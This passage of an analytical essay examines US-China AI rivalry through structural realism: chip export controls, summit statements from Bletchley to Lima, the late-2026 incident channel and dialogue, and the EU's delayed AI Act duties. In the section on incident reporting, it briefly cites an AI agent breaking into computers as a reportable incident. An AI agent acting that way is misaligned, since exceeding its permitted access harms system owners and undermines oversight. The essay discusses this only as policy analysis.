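Several signs point the other way, most of them from late 2025 onwards. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. People involved compared the programme to the Manhattan Project. The government aimed to make working chips with the prototype by 2028, though sources close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The five-year plan of March 2026 was cautious but did mention general AI. Chinese authorities have also reportedly told some leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which is consistent with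 the government regarding their knowledge as a strategic asset.

These signs show that China wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers. They don't show whether its government wants superintelligence or just a prosperous economy and a modern army, because either goal would require advanced chips. The lithography programme would make little sense as part of a rush to build superintelligence, since it may not produce chips until the end of the decade.

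Much of the evidence against a race is also consistent with one. If Chinese leaders wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips for it, they would still promote useful applications, build up their own chip industry and say little about their final aim. Clearer signs of a race would be a large pool of computing power in a single project under state direction, or an order to stop publishing the best models. On present evidence, China is competing hard to avoid dependence and is probably not racing to build superintelligence, but this could change within a year or two if Chinese leaders came to believe what many American executives believe about superintelligence.

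American policy may affect whether they do. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent called for cooperation on shared risks, and China Daily replied in an editorial that Washington was promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 13 November Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told American visitors that he wanted more dialogue on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as security issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, since China would gain most from weaker controls. Still, a government that wanted its people ready for an all-out technological contest would send a different message.

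### From Bletchley to Lima

The first important statement on AI that both governments signed came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate but accepted no limits. The American and Chinese governments held their first bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they reached no agreement.

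At the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused, although the statement was no more binding than the one from Bletchley. The change of president explains the refusal better than any change in the balance of power. DeepSeek's success with its R1 model a few weeks earlier may have made Americans more anxious about their lead, but Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI the day R1 came out, too soon to be reacting to it. His vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation at the summit.

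The United States also reversed itself on military AI. In September 2024 it endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military use, which China declined to support. In February 2026, at a meeting in Spain, neither country signed a similar declaration, though 35 of the 85 countries present did.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Structural realists can easily explain this. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither gave up an advantage by making the promise, because neither country is known to have planned to automate the decision. The promise is also impossible to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. They think a weaker state that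 is losing ground may be tempted to do the same. If AI ever made Chinese missiles much easier to destroy, China would have a stronger motive to automate the launch decision than it had to promise human control.

### The agreements of late 2026

The September 2026 agreement covered a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place "in November". The different names make it uncertain whether the governments have superintelligence or ordinary AI in mind.

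The talks grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the first round as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and two economic officials, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, are in charge. Negotiators can more easily offer chips in return for safety commitments if the same people handle both, and Grieco's theory suggests that such side payments could help. But a quarrel over tariffs could then end the safety talks as well.

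A useful channel needs rules for reporting incidents as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the two countries might not have had to tell each other about the Hugging Face break-in.

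California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report such incidents, but to a state office with no role in foreign policy. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

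Bessent had more ambitious plans for the November talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. This would go well beyond the Lima statement. The Chinese foreign ministry referred more vaguely to preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Bessent also did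 not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The two countries' armed forces may understand the agreed principle quite differently.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December neither appeared to have announced any result. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first subject in these talks to affect the companies' commercial plans, so it would be a better test of how far rivals will cooperate.

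Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to accept limits. His argument resembles the earlier example of a leader and a laggard. So far he is right that neither government has signed anything that would slow its AI development.

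The tone has changed more than the commitments. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy and a well-known advocate of containing Chinese power, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China". He said he wanted a favourable balance of power in the region and was open to a deal. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that the two countries' armed forces had held working meetings that November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, but that a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Colby's aim of a favourable balance leaves more room for agreement than Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, although the United States was in nearly the same position when each man spoke.

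### Europe and the middle powers

The EU is rich enough to matter in AI but has no company close to the frontier. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

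A structural realist could see the EU's decision to delay some of its AI rules, without removing them, as an effect of US-Chinese competition on a third party. European governments had worried since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness that regulation was holding their companies back, and Trump's government had pressed them to relax their digital rules. But there was also an administrative reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The EU kept its separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the law that delayed the other rules also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

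Smaller countries have sometimes been able to block what the great powers wanted to do. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML export them there since 2019. The American export controls of October 2022 would have been much weaker if the Netherlands and Japan had not restricted exports of their own chip-making machines in 2023. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan makes the chips.

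Realists will answer, largely correctly, that the Dutch and the Japanese acted under American pressure and that both rely on the United States for their defence. But American officials had to negotiate with them for months, and the resulting controls differed from the American ones in ways that let Chinese companies keep buying some equipment. Middle powers can also give rivals a place to meet. Britain invited China to Bletchley over the objections of some of its own politicians, and without that invitation the United States and China might not have signed a common statement on AI until much later.

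The middle powers have had much less success when they sought limits without the support of both great powers. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration on military AI made in Spain, though their armed forces were the two it most needed to cover. A coalition that controlled chipmaking machines, memory chips and chip factories could in theory demand safety rules in return for supplies, but its members would have to defy the United States, which protects most of them.

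### The episodes compared

The structural predictions in this table are ones a realist could reasonably have made beforehand, knowing only that the United States had a modest lead over a capable rival.

| Episode | Structural prediction | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022–23 | The leader denies its rival the best chips | Strict controls, tightened after a year | Structure for the aim, officials' beliefs about AI for the timing |
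| Repeal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Unclear, since both keeping and repealing it could serve the rivalry | Repeal before the rule took effect | Nvidia's lobbying, allies' complaints and Trump's interest in Gulf deals |
| H20 ban and reversal, 2025 | A steady ban, unless the rival can retaliate | Ban in April, sales allowed in July | Chinese pressure over rare earths, with lobbying by Nvidia |
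| Opening for the H200, December 2025 | No sale of chips that would narrow the gap | Sales allowed for 25% of the proceeds | Trump's wish for a deal and Nvidia's interests; structure kept newer chips off limits |
| China's few H200 orders, 2026 | Buy everything in a short race, avoid dependence in a long one | Very few orders | A long rivalry, as Chinese leaders see it |
| US refusal to sign in Paris, February 2025 | The same choice as at Bletchley, since neither text was binding | The United States signed in 2023 and refused in 2025 | Change of president |
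| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Agreement, because it cost neither side anything | Agreement without inspections | Structure and a shared fear of accidents |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Cheap cooperation at most | A channel with no published rules | Alarm at AI incidents and the presidents' diplomacy, within limits that rivalry set |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Looser rules for fear of falling behind | Delay, with some new bans | Economic competition and late technical standards |
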